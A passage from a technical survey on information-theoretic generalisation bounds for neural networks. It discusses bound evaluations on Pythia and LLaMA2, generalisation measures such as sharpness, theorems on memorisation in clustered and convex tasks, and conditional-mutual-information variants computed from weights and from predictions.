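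Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each. At 20 tokens per weight, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget, the two largest terms alone come to about 2.0 nats for every size of model, and only the smaller terms shrink as models grow. To show that the two largest terms should shrink too, they estimated the information in each model from its loss curve, using the prequential formula. This information grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times the weights and 100 times the data would hold ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per token.

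That is a good reason to expect larger models to have smaller gaps, but not yet a proof. The prequential estimate is not a guaranteed limit on the information, so putting it into the bound gives only an estimate of a guarantee. The prequential estimate was also larger than the plain count of stored bits over the range of Pythia models, and the fitted curves for the two cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights.

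Counting weights may not be necessary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead counts the features active in a model's internal representation, around 10,000 to 25,000 of them. It obtains limits of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, which are only modestly better than the 15.62 and 17.97 that guessing gives. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses a later stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

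### Which of two networks will do better?

The LLaMA2 results show why a guaranteed limit is a poor way to choose between networks. The larger models had a lower training loss but a looser limit, because ten times as many weights at the same precision make the square-root term about 3.2 times as large. Choosing by the limit would mean taking the 7-billion-weight model over the 70-billion-weight one.

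An upper limit on the gap between training and test error doesn't determine which of two networks has the smaller gap. Suppose two networks trained on 50,000 images store 500 and 5,000 nats, which limits their gaps to 7 and 22 percentage points. The actual gaps could still be 5 points and 1 point. A network can also have a small gap and a high test error. For example, a classifier that ignores its input stores no information and has no gap on average, but with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. Comparisons therefore make sense only between networks that fit their training data about equally well.

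Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison of generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and checked how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation. Surprisingly, some popular measures failed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that measures of flatness did better than measures based on weight size, margins or the course of training.

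Some of the better-performing measures, including some of those closest to information in the weights, still did not predict generalisation very well. Two of these combined the size of the weights with their tolerance to disturbance, one using random noise and the other the worst possible change. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives their scores as 0.360 and 0.398, on a scale where 1 means the measure orders every compared pair of networks correctly and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, the two measures put 68% and 70% of pairs in the right order. The paper argues that the fixed formula for combining size and tolerance may be part of the problem, and examines them together as two separate quantities instead.

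An average can also hide settings in which a measure is misleading. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined how often each measure wrongly predicted the direction of a change in generalisation under its least favourable conditions. By that standard, no existing measure did better than chance. Most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. Nearly all were poor at predicting the effects of changes in width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures did well in a large share of the conditions. Measures based on the size of the weights were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

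Rescaling a network changes its sharpness without changing its outputs, but this does not fully explain why sharpness fails to predict generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested measures that rescaling cannot alter and found that they were also poor indicators. They correlated with generalisation in some narrow groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of image alterations. The correlation disappeared when all the models were compared together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers even within groups. The study advises against blanket statements such as "flatter minima generalize better".

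Counting curved directions is more promising than adding up their curvature. In a classical statistical model with d parameters and n training examples, the expected gap between training and test loss is about d/n nats for large n, however sharp the curvature in each direction. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) extends this reasoning to neural networks with a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which counts weakly curved directions as fractions. Ji and colleagues' formula for the estimated learning coefficient counts directions in much the same way.

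Shoham and Mor-Yosef show that their measure captures the expected gap if the network is calibrated (its predicted probabilities match how often it is right) and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with certain derivatives of its outputs. For uncalibrated networks, they connect the measure to an older statistical criterion and find that it remains reliable unless the network is too confident, as classifiers trained until they fit every example often are. *Rényi Sharpness* proposes another measure and reports a strong correlation with generalisation, but earlier measures also looked good until researchers tried them on a wider range of networks.

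The two large comparisons were made before researchers applied local volume and the learning coefficient to neural networks, so there is much less evidence on these two measures. Scherlis and Belrose's overfitted CIFAR-10 network ended up with a smaller local volume than the normal one, as expected, but for much of training its volume was the larger of the two. Bernstein and Yue's information content ranked three MNIST tasks correctly, but it cannot rank two networks trained on the same labels.

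### Tasks that require memorisation

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its entire training set and can still predict well, so storing a lot of information does not necessarily make a learner generalise badly. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks on which a learner could not predict as well if it stored less.

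In one task, each example is a string of d binary digits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. Each cluster fixes the digits at some positions, and the rest are random. Suppose d is 1,000, a cluster fixes 100 positions, and the training set contains only one example from it. A new example from the same cluster will match the stored one in about 550 positions, while an unrelated string will match it in about 500, with a typical variation of 16. If the learner stores only half the positions, the difference shrinks from 50 to 25 but the typical variation only falls to 11, so it makes more mistakes. The learner can't tell from a single example which 100 digits are useful, so it has to store all 1,000, of which 900 are noise.

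Brown and colleagues prove that on such tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must store on the order of nd bits about its n training examples, where d is the length of each example in bits. They count only information that would be new to someone who already knew the full data distribution. When a learner stores this much, the Xu and Raginsky bound grows in proportion to √d and guarantees nothing for long strings, however well the learner performs. In a related task, predicting the next symbol of a string, the learner must store a large subset of the examples almost completely.

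The theorem applies to any algorithm and any type of model, including deep networks, but only on these tasks. The proof requires many small, independent clusters that each appear once in the training data. Real text and images contain many rare cases, but they are not independent, since a network can learn from common animals what to look for in a rare one. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker version to hold without independence. They also trained small neural networks on synthetic clusters and recovered the single examples from the networks' outputs.

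With more data, a learner needs to memorise less. With ten examples from the cluster above, only about two of the 900 random positions would agree in all ten by chance, so the learner could discard nearly all the noise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) studies this trade-off for two-class tasks, and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) summarises the finding as a gradual decline in the memorisation needed.

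### Convex problems

The other main counterexamples come from stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner chooses weights to minimise an average loss over an unknown distribution. The loss on each example changes at a limited rate as the weights change, and it is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Some algorithms, including SGD, solve these problems with a number of examples that doesn't depend on the number of weights d, so the problems are a simple model of learning with more weights than data.

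Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that the information nevertheless depends on d. If an algorithm needs m examples to get within ε of the lowest possible test loss, with ε below 1/54, then for some data distribution

$$I(w;D)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon^{5}m^{6}}\right)$$

where Ω̃ means "at least of this order, apart from logarithmic factors". The proof uses about the easiest problem one can think of, which is estimating the mean of a set of vectors under squared error.

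The general formula is weak for realistic sizes. The best algorithms need m of order 1/ε², which reduces the right-hand side to d/m^3.5. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is less than one unit of information unless d exceeds 30 billion. Livni's second theorem gives a stronger result, that the information is at least of order d/m for learners that come within about 1/m of the lowest training loss on the same mean-estimation problems. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, this makes the Xu and Raginsky bound of order 1, while the actual excess test loss is of order 0.001.

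Livni's result also applies to algorithms that add noise to the weights, as Achille and colleagues do when they define information in the weights. Noise small enough to preserve the solution is too small to erase the surplus information. Using the information about each single example, as Bu and colleagues do, doesn't avoid Livni's lower bound either, because the bound also applies to the sum of those amounts.

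These results don't extend to ordinary deep networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights. They do apply to a degenerate network that has only a bias for each output and trains on squared error, because its task is exactly Livni's mean estimation. So no one can prove that every accurate neural network stores little about its data. The convex results leave open how much an image classifier or a language model has to store.

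### Counting examples instead of bits

Mutual information makes no distinction between storing one long example in full and storing a little about each of many. A network that had copied a single photograph could hold millions of bits about its training set and still generalise perfectly. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, offered a measure that limits each example to one bit:

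1. Draw n pairs of examples.
2. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set.
3. Train the network.
4. Show an observer all 2n examples and the weights. The *conditional mutual information*, or CMI, is the amount the weights reveal about the coin flips.

The CMI is always finite because it cannot exceed n bits. The generalisation gap is at most of order √(CMI/n). Copying a photograph into the weights adds only one bit to the CMI. But if the weights reveal every coin flip, the CMI reaches n bits and the bound is a constant that doesn't shrink with more data.

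In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that for every learner that gets within ε of the best test loss in convex problems, there is a data distribution on which its conditional mutual information (CMI) is at least of order 1/ε². The best learners need a number of examples of the same order, so for an ε of 0.01 both are of the order of 10,000. A learner that uses its data efficiently must therefore reveal a constant fraction of its training set, and they construct an adversary that can identify those examples. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, both numbers drop to order 1/ε, but the fraction is still constant. Variants of CMI that consider one example at a time have the same limitation.

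*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) proposes measuring a compressed copy of the weights instead, made by projecting them onto a random space with fewer dimensions and rounding the result. The new bound shrinks as 1/√n on the counterexamples of Livni and of Attias and colleagues. The paper also proves that for any learner that memorises, there is another that doesn't memorise and has a comparable generalisation error. It concludes that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation in these problems.

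This seems to contradict Attias and colleagues, but the two results may concern different quantities. In this field, "generalisation error" usually means the gap between training and test loss, and a compressed learner with a small gap can still have a high test loss. Attias and colleagues' theorem is about learners with a low test loss.

### Information in the predictions

Another reply, from *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021), is to compute the CMI from the network's predictions on the pairs of examples instead of from its weights. Under deterministic training, each choice of training examples usually leads to different weights, so someone who knows the algorithm can work out every coin flip from the weights. The weight-based CMI then reaches its maximum even if the networks behave almost identically. A photograph hidden in idle weights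 doesn't affect any prediction, so it adds nothing to the prediction-based CMI.

A network's predictions can still reveal which examples it was trained on, even when it makes no errors on new ones. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of 0.999 on every training example and 0.95 on every new one. The probabilities identify the training set perfectly, so the measured information is as high as it can be, although the network makes no errors on either set. Using cross-entropy losses instead of probabilities doesn't help, because the loss is also lower on every training example than on any new one. Recording only whether each answer is right does help. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes such refinements as discarding information that is irrelevant to the loss, which can sharpen the bounds. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and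 colleagues, 2026) brings many of these variants into one family, with the original mutual-information bound as a limiting case, and derives tighter bounds.

Measuring information in the predictions rather than the weights, and then in the losses, brings the bound closer to the true generalisation gap but reveals less about what the network has stored. Computing the bound also requires many networks trained on different selections and an unused example from each pair, and those unused examples can be used to measure the test error directly.
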